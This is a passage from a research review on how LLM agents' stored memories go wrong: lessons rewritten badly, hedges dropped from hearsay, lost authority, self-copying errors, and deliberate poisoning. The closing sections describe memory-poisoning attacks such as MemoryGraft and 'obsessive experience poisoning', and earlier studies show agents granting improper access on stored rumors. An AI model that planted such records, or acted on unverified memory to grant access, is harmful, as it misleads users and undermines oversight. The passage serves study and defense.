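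Both parts of the design helped. On a test of facts that changed over a long text, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 27.0% when the agent could no longer open its summaries. On a test of choosing software tools, it fell from 78.7% to 65.7% when the system cut off old messages instead of summarizing them. A few failure records also improved with time. The agent had blamed some failures on its way of searching a room. Later searches in similar tasks succeeded, and this new evidence led it to revise the notes to say only that searching had taken many steps.

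### Letting the agent choose

Zhang and colleagues also let the model decide after each update whether to keep a solved puzzle, delete it or consolidate it. It mostly kept the puzzles and wrote few general lessons. This usually worked better than forcing it to consolidate every time, but the freedom to choose whether to consolidate doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The model did just as well when it could only keep or delete puzzles. When it had only its general lessons, it did no better than without memory.

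Repeated runs also make the benefit of choice look less certain. When the model updated its memory after every puzzle, it scored 49.0% when it had a choice and 43.2% when it was forced to consolidate. With batches of 32 puzzles, the scores were 55.4% and 59.0%. Batch size mattered more than whether the model had a choice, probably because a model that sees more puzzles at once can group them better. An agent that can't tell good lessons from bad ones won't necessarily know when to stop consolidating, and the four newer models' scores in OpenCode still fell even though they had more freedom.

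### Trying to prove a lesson wrong

A stricter approach is to test each lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, first looked at lessons stored without such tests. These often helped on tasks similar to the one that produced them but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, which fits the finding that rewriting is dangerous when it removes the conditions under which a lesson applies.

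In their system, a model has to write each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check the outcome. For the invoice agent, these might be:

- Condition: the table is large.
- Change: export one week at a time.
- Expected effect: the export finishes without a timeout.
- Check: the file exists and contains every row.

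The agent then tries the lesson temporarily on three groups of tasks. By default, there are 8 tasks where it ought to help, 16 designed to expose it as too broad, and 16 that the agent could already do. For each task, the system calculates

change = score with the lesson − score without it

where scores run from 0 to 1. The lesson enters the store if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 0.03, fails on no more than 5% of the second and lowers the average on the third by no more than 0.01. If it helps but fails in a recognizable set of cases, the model gets one chance to narrow the condition. Otherwise the system rejects it.

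The invoice agent's lesson would probably fail at the start. If the server was no longer busy, large tables would export just as well without the lesson, so its average gain would be close to zero.

In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the first group of tasks to qualify. Those 101 failed 22.8% of the tests designed to refute them, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons. A system that checked only whether a lesson helped would have stored all of them. When the researchers removed the refutation tests, the share of harmful lessons in the store rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Overall performance changed less, with success on a set of web tasks falling from 39.8% to 37.4%.

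The tests use a lot of compute, because a single proposal requires 80 runs (40 tasks, each with and without the lesson) and the agent can make up to three proposals after every task. Sixteen refutation tests are also not very many, since a lesson that fails 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05).

The method also needs outcomes that software can check, such as whether a file exists. When a model judged the lessons instead, success on the web tasks fell to 36.7%. Even a reliable check measures only whether a lesson helps, so a lesson with a false explanation can pass if its advice is good. For example, "Retry the export, because large tables need a second attempt" would do well in every test where the export failed because the server was briefly busy, since retrying would work regardless of the table's size.

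## Tentative remarks stored as facts

A rewrite can also mislead by changing only how certain a record sounds. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested this with an agent that controls access to computer resources. An invented employee, Alice, has the lowest of four clearance levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner). Someone mentions in a conversation that she has become an admin, and software stores the remark. The agent later reads the record and decides whether to grant Alice's requests, deny them or escalate them to a person.

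Kwon compared mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to extract facts from conversations, with a simple store that saves every message word for word. In ten trials with the same remark, both products stored a flat statement about Alice's clearance every time, and they did the same with four other phrasings. One speaker complained about a broken coffee machine and added that "Alice made admin last Friday". mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week".

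None of the five remarks contains a hedge (a word such as "probably" that weakens a claim), although Kwon describes them as hedged. The speakers assert the promotion casually. The scoring also counted a record as altered if it gave no sign of who had made the claim, rather than if it had lost a hedge. The word-for-word store passed because it puts "user:" in front of each message. The test therefore shows that the products dropped the speaker and the chatty tone, but it can't show that they dropped any doubt.

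The original wording also protected only one of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which granted no improper requests after reading it. The other four granted just as many as they did with the rewritten record.

### Remarks with real hedges

Smaller tests have used hedged remarks. In one, Kwon gave claims about twelve people to Zep, a product that stores facts as a network of linked entries. Zep stored 11 of 12 rumors and all 12 claims attributed to a named speaker as unqualified facts, but it never did this with "probably an admin".

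In a follow-up test in *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gave mem0 ten pieces of hearsay, and it stored eight. A program that compares each record with its source flagged five of the eight for losing something like a hedge or a speaker. From the source "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg," mem0 stored a record that began "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". Its model had made up the date. With only eight records, the true rate of such losses could be anywhere from about 31% to 86%, and the program also makes mistakes.

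Lost hedges seem to be much rarer in ordinary business email than in conversations written to include hearsay. Kwon had a model write records from the emails of the energy company Enron and judged 29 of 94 to be misleading. Only two of the 29 had lost a hedge or a similar qualification. The other 27 contained false, invented or inferred claims, such as a working relationship between two people who had merely received the same question. In the hearsay conversations, 11 of 20 misleading records had lost a qualification. Kwon labeled all the records alone and repeated only 70% of the labels on a second pass, so the direction of this difference is more reliable than its size.

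Some independent evidence comes from outside agent memory. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese medical videos contained fewer conversational hedges than the transcripts. The summaries contained more formal hedges, but not enough to make up for the loss.

### Which wordings the agents obeyed

Kwon put the false claim directly into the agent's input to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the store. The table shows how often each model granted a request that Alice's real clearance didn't allow.

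| Claim in the input | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, from a forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
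| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming a source had little effect, except on Claude Haiku 4.5. Hedges greatly reduced the rate, though "probably" only halved it for two of the older models.

The 81% figure repeats because of the mix of requests in the test. Every model received the same 72 requests, and about 58 of them were for things that an admin may use and a viewer may not. Any model that treats the claim as true will grant only those requests and score 81%. When Kwon instead tested one request at each level above viewer, the same behavior gave 67%, because the models granted the editor and admin requests and refused the owner one. The five identical figures show that all five models treated the claim as true, but they aren't five separate estimates of how often agents do so.

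Some hedges had almost no effect on whether models granted requests. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" the same as "Alice is an admin". In explaining 19 grants, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the weak evidence. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 but still granted the requests. GPT-5.4, a newer model, granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, so this weakness may be shrinking.

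### A true remark that went out of date

Stored memories can cause trouble even when nobody plants a false claim. Kwon also wrote conversations in which Alice really had become an admin but later lost the role. If the conversation mentioned the loss, both products stored it, and the agent made no improper grants in 16 requests. If the loss happened elsewhere, the products kept the old promotion as an unqualified fact, and the agent made improper grants in 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

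A word-for-word store would also have kept the outdated remark, since no store can record a change it never receives. Kwon didn't test one, so the results don't show how much harm came from the rewriting. One of the two records used "around June 19, 2026", which lets a reader work out its age, while the other used "last week", which gives a wrong date as soon as the week is over.

### Labels, warnings and a second source

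A developer could leave the flat claim unchanged and label it as unverified. Kwon tried this in two versions of the access task, with inconsistent results. The table gives the share of requests wrongly granted without and with the label.

| Model | Claim placed in the input | Record stored by mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77% → 18% | 72% → 52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 77% → 33% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% → 71% | 72% → 28% |
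| GPT-4o-mini | 77% → 77% | 72% → 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% → 77% | 72% → 34% |

The label helped the two Claude models most in the first version and least in the second. Kwon argues that a model can ignore a label because the label leaves the confident sentence intact. That could explain why labels are weak, but not why the order of the models reversed. The phrase "recorded but never verified" also reads much like a label, yet it stopped nearly every improper grant. The exact phrasing evidently matters, but these tests don't isolate which part matters.

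A stronger instruction told the agent that the record was unreliable and that it must escalate any decision that depended on it. Improper grants fell to zero in the access task, but only because the agent escalated every request. The record was its only information about Alice's clearance, so every decision depended on it. When Kwon repeated the test with correct records, all five models still escalated every request, although they had decided every one correctly without the warning.

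Three of the models then got access to a staff directory with Alice's true clearance. Each made the right decision on all 30 requests and escalated none, even though the stored record was false. However, the directory was always right and contained the whole answer, so an agent with no memory could have done as well. The result shows that these models follow a good source over a bad record, but it doesn't show what they would do if both were doubtful.

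### Authority collapse

A claim can be true and still not justify an action. If a stranger's email mentions that a user lives in Seattle, an assistant may remember this, but it shouldn't change the user's delivery address because of it. When an agent consolidates its memories, it may keep such a claim but lose the information about its source that limited how the agent could use it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authority collapse".

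The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated a fact or preference. In the other, the same content came from a source that couldn't authorize the later action, such as a tool or the assistant itself. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model. The remaining combination avoided it only by storing none of the unauthorized claims.

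The problem was less frequent than that count suggests. On average, the models left out 74% of the unauthorized claims, stored 18% with too much authority and stored 8% properly. But about two-thirds of the claims they stored had lost the limits on their use.

The researchers then gave agents single records and a task that depended on them.

| What the agent received | Took the action when forbidden | Took it when permitted |
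|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source named in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in the text and authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Given only the claim, the agents couldn't distinguish the two cases. The general warning reduced proper and improper actions equally, much like Kwon's instruction to distrust memory. The authority labels worked far better than Kwon's "unverified" label, perhaps because each corresponds to a rule about what the agent may do, whereas "unverified" leaves the agent to decide whether a claim is too doubtful to act on. The studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

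The researchers supplied these labels, but a model could also do so. In a test that ran from conversation to action, one model labeled each record by its source. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and the number of permitted tasks completed barely changed (139 without labels and 140 with them).

### Keeping the doubt in the record

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that writes the records to keep any hedges in the original remarks. When Kwon added this instruction, improper grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. Agents still acted on statements that had been confident from the start, so the instruction didn't make every record sound doubtful.

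Later rewrites can still remove the hedge. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had models compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. One note contained an uncertain claim, with the uncertainty marked either in brackets or on labeled lines such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the uncertainty 30% of the time with labeled lines and 14% with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56% of the time with labeled lines and 41% with brackets. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction and repeated the test on Haiku, with almost the same result. Labeled lines clearly work better when notes are compressed this much, but even with them Haiku lost the uncertainty in most cases.

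Having a model check each record before storing it seems less promising. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined 391 stored memories, 78 of which were unsupported or contradicted by the conversation. A Qwen model approved 85% of these when it saw only the passages they cited, and 77% when it saw more of the history and made a more detailed check. In Kwon's test of a similar check, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of 20 misleading records. It often approved them because the "core fact" had survived, as it does when a rewrite removes only the doubt.

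### Confidence as a number

Some systems store a confidence score with each record instead of relying on its wording. These scores are calibrated if they match how often the records are right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibration alone isn't enough. If 70% of a store's records are true, marking every one 0.7 gives perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone find the false ones.

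Published tests of these systems mostly don't measure how often facts stored with a given confidence are true. *Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence values in a store with values chosen by the test's designers and found an average difference of 0.106. Because the designers chose the expected values, this doesn't show how often facts marked 0.9 were true. *ZenBrain* (2026) describes a system with its own confidence values, but its calibration test covers the scores of a separate judge model. Liao and colleagues, whose system stores competing explanations, found that the right one eventually had the highest score in 88% of cases. That is useful for choosing between explanations, but the highest score may still greatly overstate how likely an explanation is to be right.

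The rules for updating these confidence scores can also inflate them. In the store that Toma and colleagues examined, each observation that supports a fact adds 0.1 to its score. If a model blamed a timeout on table size with a confidence of 0.7, three more notes repeating the guess would raise the score to 1, even if they all came from the same busy afternoon. The software also counts an old observation as support for a newer fact if it arrives late and would have changed that fact, so a conflicting report can raise the fact's score.

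Agents also tend to be overconfident about their current tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, though it still helped rank likely successes above likely failures.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, treat a record's stated confidence as only one clue to whether it is right. They train a small model to estimate the chance that a record is wrong from its age, its source and whether other records agree with it. Their system uses that estimate, together with the harm a mistake would do, to decide whether to check the record before acting. An agent might send ordinary documents to an address saved 60 days ago without asking, but confirm the same address before shipping something valuable. On simulated tasks, this reduced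 the effort spent on checking by about a third compared with a fixed policy, with nearly the same rate of harm (7.0% and 6.8%).

### From Alice's clearance to a failed tool

None of these experiments used an agent's records of its own failures, so what follows is an inference from them. Most of the evidence about hedges comes from scenarios that one author constructed.

Suppose an agent notes that "the tool may have timed out", and a later rewrite turns this into "the tool is unreliable". The rewrite has removed the doubt, as mem0 did with the rumor about Alice. It has also turned one event into a lasting property of the tool, as models did when they merged lessons that didn't belong together. An agent that reads the new version will probably avoid the tool.

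Kwon's closest test to this reversed the error by recording Alice, an admin, as having only viewer clearance. Three models refused her legitimate requests every time. When the record described her as "probably" only a viewer, Sonnet and Llama escalated the requests instead of refusing them, while GPT-4o-mini still refused them all. A hedge in a failure record might likewise lead some agents, but not others, to try a tool again.

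Preserving the original wording helps only if that wording was cautious. The invoice agent wrote in its first reflection, without hedging, that the table was too large, so an instruction to keep hedges in later rewrites would have changed nothing. Separate fields for what happened and what might have caused it would at least have prompted the agent to mark its explanation as a guess.

A record about a tool is often easier to check than one about a person's clearance, because the agent can try the tool again. Suppose a failed retry takes 30 seconds and copying the table by hand takes ten minutes. Retrying first saves time on average if it has more than a 5% chance of working (0.5 ÷ 10), so the agent should retry even if the record is probably right.

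## Records that change or spread through use

Some systems alter their stores after each retrieval, although reading a record doesn't by itself change it. One recent system's developers compare these updates to reconsolidation, the proposed process by which recall makes a memory changeable. In any system that saves new records, the old ones can also influence what the new ones contain.

### Recalled memories in animals and people

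The earliest evidence for reconsolidation came from experiments on fear. *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes how Misanin and colleagues paired a noise with a shock to animals' feet, then tried to disrupt the animals' memory of it by passing a current through the brain. The current disrupted the memory immediately after training but not a day later, when the memory had apparently settled. But if the researchers played the noise again just before applying the current, the current disrupted the day-old memory too.

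Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux revived the idea in 2000 with a more precise method. They taught rats to fear a tone and played it again a day later. They then infused the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with a drug that blocks protein production. In later tests, these rats froze much less when they heard the tone. The drug had no such effect on rats that had not heard the tone again, so the reminder seemed to have made the memory vulnerable.

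Many animal experiments support the basic finding. *Protein degradation and protein synthesis in long-term memory formation* lists similar results for several kinds of fear memory and for memories of places and objects. In *Activity Dependent Protein Degradation Is Critical for the Formation and Stability*, blocking protein breakdown after a reminder prevented the usual memory loss. This fits the idea that the brain partly takes a recalled memory apart before storing it again. In *Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation*, Fukushima, Zhang and colleagues (2014) found that a reminder can also strengthen a memory in mice.

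The effect depends on the memory and the brain region. Blum, Runyan and Dash (2006) blocked protein production in the prefrontal cortex after recall and found no impairment, whether the recall came one day or 30 days after training (*Inhibition of prefrontal protein synthesis following recall does not disrupt memory*). Researchers also disagree about how reconsolidation relates to extinction, in which an animal learns from repeated harmless exposures that a signal no longer predicts danger. *How Fear Memory is Updated* sets out several accounts, and the molecular evidence doesn't yet show which is correct.

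The evidence from people is less consistent. Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet reported in 2009 that taking propranolol, a blood-pressure drug, before a reminder removed people's startle response to a picture they had learned to fear. Kindt's laboratory failed to repeat the result in a study published in 2014. Schiller and colleagues reported in 2010 that fear did not return in people who had a reminder shortly before extinction training, but a preregistered replication by Chalkia and colleagues in 2020 found no lasting benefit. It is well established that some treatments after a reminder can impair some animal memories, but researchers still dispute whether they reliably change human memories.

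In the drug experiments, the reminder made the memory vulnerable to a second intervention but did not impair it by itself. For an agent, the important question is therefore what software or a model does after retrieval. Either can change the links between records, rewrite their text, or save a new record influenced by the old ones.

### Changing the links

*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents REALM, a system that stores an agent's records in a network, joined by links with weights from 0 to 1. To answer a question, the agent finds a few starting records and follows links from them. A higher weight makes a linked record more likely to end up in the agent's input. Afterwards, a model looks at the records that the agent retrieved together and can add, strengthen or weaken links between them.

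The model gives each of these decisions a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. When it strengthens a link of weight *w*, the rule is

new *w* = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *c*

If each decision has a confidence of 0.4, the first raises a weight of 0.5 to 0.7, and the second raises it to 0.82. The steps get smaller as the weight approaches 1.

REALM's update is only loosely comparable to reconsolidation, because it doesn't change the text of the records. But if the agent often retrieves a false diagnosis alongside other notes about the export tool, the model might strengthen the links between them, and the agent would then retrieve the diagnosis more often. Song and colleagues didn't test this with false records.

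REALM answered 75.97% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, 7.17 points above the best rival. On LongMemEval, a similar test, it scored 65.11% and led by 1.31 points, but it got only 37% of the questions about users' preferences right, compared with 73% for one rival. Both leads reflect the whole system, including its new ways of building and searching the network, so they don't measure the effect of reconsolidation. Song and colleagues report that reconsolidation improved accuracy in separate tests.

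### Rewriting the text

A-Mem, a system from 2025, can change its existing records. When a new record arrives, a model links it to similar older ones and may update their descriptions. The updates happen when a record is added rather than when a user asks a question, but the model still has to retrieve the old records to revise them.

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies a more extreme design than scheduled consolidation, which rewrites notes between tasks. The agent relies on a single running summary of its task, and at every step a model writes a new summary from the previous one, the last action and the latest observation. The agent depends on each new summary for its next action. If one summary wrongly records a step as done, the next may repeat the claim simply because the previous one included it.

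Choi and colleagues followed the claims in one run and found that some wrong ones persisted despite observations that should have corrected them. A single run can't show how often this happens. They also tried four kinds of extra training, and the best one raised task scores in two simulated environments. Their claim-by-claim check covered only a run without the extra training, so the higher scores don't show that the summaries became more accurate. They warn against counting errors alone, since a model could remove every error by forgetting the task's whole history. A fair test must also count the true claims that survive.

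### Agents imitate what they retrieve

An old record can shape a new one even if its text never changes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with one agent that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent saw one to four similar past tasks and its stored outputs for them. The more closely the new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

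Imitating stored output helps if that output is good. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under four policies for what to store. The agents mostly used GPT-4o-mini.

| What the system stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task as well | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only tasks that a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
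| Only tasks that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of them. Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test to find out whether copied errors were responsible. They kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced each stored output with the correct path, and the agent immediately did better. With unfiltered storage, the gap between the corrected and original versions grew as the test went on, which suggests that errors were building up in the store.

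Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had repeatedly preceded poor results. When they judged results against the right answers, this raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model judged them instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the method then deleted good examples.

These records were examples of past work, without any explanation of what went wrong. An agent might be less inclined to copy an output labeled "failure", but a failed run doesn't get that label if a judge mistakes it for a success.

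### When copied errors die out

Whether errors spread depends on how likely the agent is to repeat them. Suppose a store holds *n* records about the export tool. A fraction *f* of them falsely say that the tool is broken, and the rest correctly say that a retry works. After each task the agent adds one record, and nothing ever leaves the store. If the new record has a chance *g* of being false, the average change in the false share is

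(*g* − *f*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The false share therefore tends to fall when *g* is smaller than *f* and rise when *g* is larger.

In the first case, the agent reads one record at random before writing a new one. If the record it reads is false, the agent repeats it 80% of the time and otherwise writes a true one. If the record is true, the agent always writes a true one. With 60 false records out of 100, the chance that the next one is false is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Because this is below 60%, the false share tends to fall, and the same is true at any starting share above zero. The false records remain stored, but true ones gradually outnumber them.

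Suppose the agent reads three records and follows the majority. In a large store where a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that at least two of the three are false is 3*f*² − 2*f*³. The table shows the chance that the next record is false if the agent always follows a false majority, and if it sometimes rejects one and writes a true record instead.

| False share now | Always follows | Rejects 1 in 20 | Rejects 1 in 5 |
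|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 20.5% | 17.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 61.6% | 51.8% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 92.3% | 77.8% |

If an agent always follows the majority, errors tend to take over its store when more than 50% of the records are false and to die out when fewer are. If the agent rejects one false majority in 20, this tipping point rises to about 56%, and a store above it drifts toward 94% false. If the agent rejects more than one in nine, errors tend to die out whatever share of the records is false at the start.

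Correcting a store early also takes fewer added records. If 6 of 10 records are false, adding three true ones brings the false share below 50% (6 ÷ 13 is 46%). If 60 of 100 are false, it takes 21.

### A store written by its own reader

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop with real models in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. Each store began with ten records of a number belonging to an invented company. In the main test, nine of the ten had the same wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent received eight randomly chosen records and answered a plain question about the number, and software added the answer to the store. The prompt contained no warning about errors, and nothing was deleted.

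The main test had 220 runs, with five models and 44 different facts. In 173 runs, more than half of the final store was false, with an average of 95%. In 39 runs the store mostly recovered, ending at an average of 16% false. Only 8 runs ended between these two groups. In the most extreme runs, 159 of the 160 final records were false, and the only true one was the true record the store started with. The researchers planted the first nine errors, and the agent wrote the rest itself while trying to answer correctly.

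In each of two runs with the model Gemma 3 27B, seven of the eight records at the first step were false. In one run, the agent gave the true number anyway, then wrote it in 148 of the 150 new records. In the other, it copied the false number and never wrote the true one.

Runs ended near the extremes because models were more likely to write a false record when they had just read more false records, as in the majority example. Chen and colleagues measured these copying rates and simulated the loop with a simple program in place of each model. For every model, the simulated share of takeovers was within about 9 percentage points of the actual share.

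The formula for the average change can't predict a single run, though. At the start, four of the five models had a lower chance of writing a false record than the share of false records already in the store. That share should have tended to fall, but errors took over in most of these models' runs. In 12 of the 15 runs in an early batch, the direction of change after two steps matched the final result. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this. The result also depends on the particular fact, since in a version with some guaranteed corrections, all five models ended mostly wrong on four facts and mostly right on five others.

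Errors took over in half of Gemma's 20 runs even when only one record in ten was false at the start. This also happened with more capable models. Starting from nine false records, errors took over in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o.

Questions about invented companies are hard for a model because it can't know the right answers from its training. Chen and colleagues also tested models on the capitals of real places, making every retrieved record false. The models copied the error 71% of the time for the places they knew least about and 41% of the time for those they knew best. For invented facts in the same test, they always copied it. An agent's notes about its own failures are more like the invented facts, because a model can't know from its training whether, for example, a server was busy on 3 April.

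The 39 recoveries are some evidence that an agent can overcome an error in its store without outside information. The original false records were still there, but the agent had written enough true ones to outnumber them. When the facts are invented, a recovery may also be due more to chance, or to one number looking more plausible than another, than to good judgment.

### Helping a store recover

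Chen and colleagues then replaced 45 of the 150 answers with guaranteed true records and varied only their timing. In 220 runs for each schedule, the final false share averaged 59% of its possible maximum when the true records came first, 67% when they were spread evenly and 77% when they came last. Checking an agent's first few records may therefore help more than a larger cleanup later.

Two other remedies were less reliable. One accepted a new answer only if it agreed with most of the records the agent had just read. This helped or did no harm when most of the stored records were true at the start. When most were false, the filter rejected corrections, and in a test of three models all the stores ended about 99% false, compared with 73% to 93% without the filter. The other labeled each record with its origin, which reduced takeovers in only two of the five models. Knowing that the agent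 wrote a record doesn't help if the agent's records are right as often as those from other sources.

Most agents retrieve records by similarity, not at random, which also affects the outcome. In a small test with two models, similarity search cut takeovers from 53% to 3% when one record in ten was false, but raised them from 93% to 100% when nine in ten were false. The search kept returning nearly the same records, so the agent rarely saw anything that might have changed its answer. Similarity search may therefore make an agent safer than the main results suggest, but only if its first records are good.

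### Deleting the original lesson

Suppose someone discovers that the invoice agent's note, "The export tool is unreliable. Copy tables by hand", is wrong and deletes it. The store still contains the log of the supplier task, which the agent completed by following the note. A model that draws lessons from the log might then write "Copy supplier lists row by row." This repeats the bad advice without mentioning the export tool, and the advice is now based on a task that succeeded.

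*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes "error reproduction", in which a faulty stored rule influences a run and a model then draws a new rule with the same error from the log of that run. Deleting the first rule doesn't change the log or remove any rules already drawn from it. This follows from how such stores work, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a deleted rule returns.

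Wang and colleagues looked in six sets of runs for signs that flawed rules produce other flawed rules. They flagged a rule if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most sets, new rules were flagged more often if they came from runs that had used a flagged rule, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the old and new rules look harmful. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many rules were in each group, so this is only a hint that flawed rules produce others.

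Their experiments on storing advice are stronger. In their Anti-Persistence system, the agent keeps its logs and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, it either reads a few relevant logs directly or has a model turn them into advice, which it discards after the task. Wang and colleagues compared this with a version that stored the advice for later tasks.

| Model and test | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
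|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9% across nine combinations of model and test, compared with 53.5% for agents that reused only logs and 49.0% for agents that reused only stored lessons. The higher average for logs than for lessons agrees with the earlier finding that agents often do better with their original runs than with general advice.

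False lessons may be only part of the reason. In another shopping test, using GPT-5.5 to screen each lesson before storing it raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Perhaps lessons written in advance, even sound ones, suited the new tasks less well than advice written specifically for them.

Discarding advice doesn't fully stop its errors from spreading, because the logs still contain whatever the agent did while following it. Tracing a lesson back to its source run may not expose the error either. The lesson "Copy supplier lists row by row" links to a run that succeeded, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong. The log would also need to list the stored records that the agent had read before it acted. Wang and colleagues define such a list for their analysis. With that list, someone who deletes the note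 about the export tool could find the supplier run and recheck every lesson drawn from it.

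## Experiences planted by an attacker

The false records described so far came from mistakes, but an attacker could also plant them deliberately. Agents read emails, web pages and project files written by strangers, and may save notes on what they read. A stranger who influences one note can affect every later task that retrieves it, long after the source is gone. If several people share the store, all of them are exposed. The agent may also see the note under a heading such as "past experience", with no sign that an outsider influenced it.

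A few planted records can make up a large share of what an agent retrieves. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, gave a data-analysis agent a document that led it to build a store of 110 records. One hundred described sound procedures. The other ten recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check, and presented them as proven successes. The ten planted records were 9% of the store but 48% of what the agent retrieved for 12 ordinary requests (23 of 48 records), because they were written to resemble common requests. The study didn't measure how often the agent then took the shortcuts.

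### Correct solutions and invented disasters

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder-to-recognize attack called "obsessive experience poisoning". The attacker is an ordinary user who can talk to the agent but can't edit its store. Each planted experience combines an unusual task, a solution meant to be correct for that task, and a disaster that supposedly follows from doing anything else. The agent reflects on several of these cases and writes a harmful rule itself.

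In one published example, a travel agent learned to check the weather before every booking. This makes sense for a beach holiday, but the agent also did it for an indoor business meeting that the user had to attend in any weather. In a medical example, the agent learned to favor the most dangerous diagnosis. It then answered "dengue fever" when the correct answer was chikungunya, a rarely fatal disease with similar symptoms.

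The published examples describe the hypothetical disasters as if they had happened, so the agent learns from failures that never took place, as some models did in the board-game experiment.

The researchers tested a simple agent and one built with the LangChain toolkit, both using GPT-4o, and the open-source assistant OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The table shows the share of questions that the simple agent and OpenClaw answered correctly. The LangChain agent's accuracy fell by similar amounts.

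| Agent and questions | No memory | Ordinary memory | Memory with planted experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, school math | 82.6% | 91.4% | 40.3% |
| Simple agent, medical exam | 84.3% | 87.1% | 42.9% |
| OpenClaw, school math | 96.0% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| OpenClaw, medical exam | 91.7% | 93.1% | 69.4% |

On tasks that required software tools, the attacker aimed to waste effort. The simple agent's average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.9, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 87%.

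Wang and colleagues break the chance of a failure into four factors:

chance of failure ≈ (rule enters the store) × (agent retrieves it) × (agent applies it) × (rule is wrong for the task)

With GPT-4o on the math questions, the planted cases produced the intended rule 77% of the time, and the agent went on to apply it 59% of the time. When the researchers left out the disasters and kept only the tasks and solutions, the agent applied the rule 15% of the time. Most of the harm thus came from unverified claims about disasters that don't appear in the agent's raw logs.

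The attack also worked best when the agent reflected only on planted cases, and it had little effect when most of the cases were ordinary. In an independent test, *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapted the attack to two other learning systems and three kinds of task, and found much lower success rates, between 0% and 20.5%. The test used a different model and counted a success only if a previously correct answer became wrong, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the success rates above 50% may not carry over to other agents.

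### Misleading a model with true records

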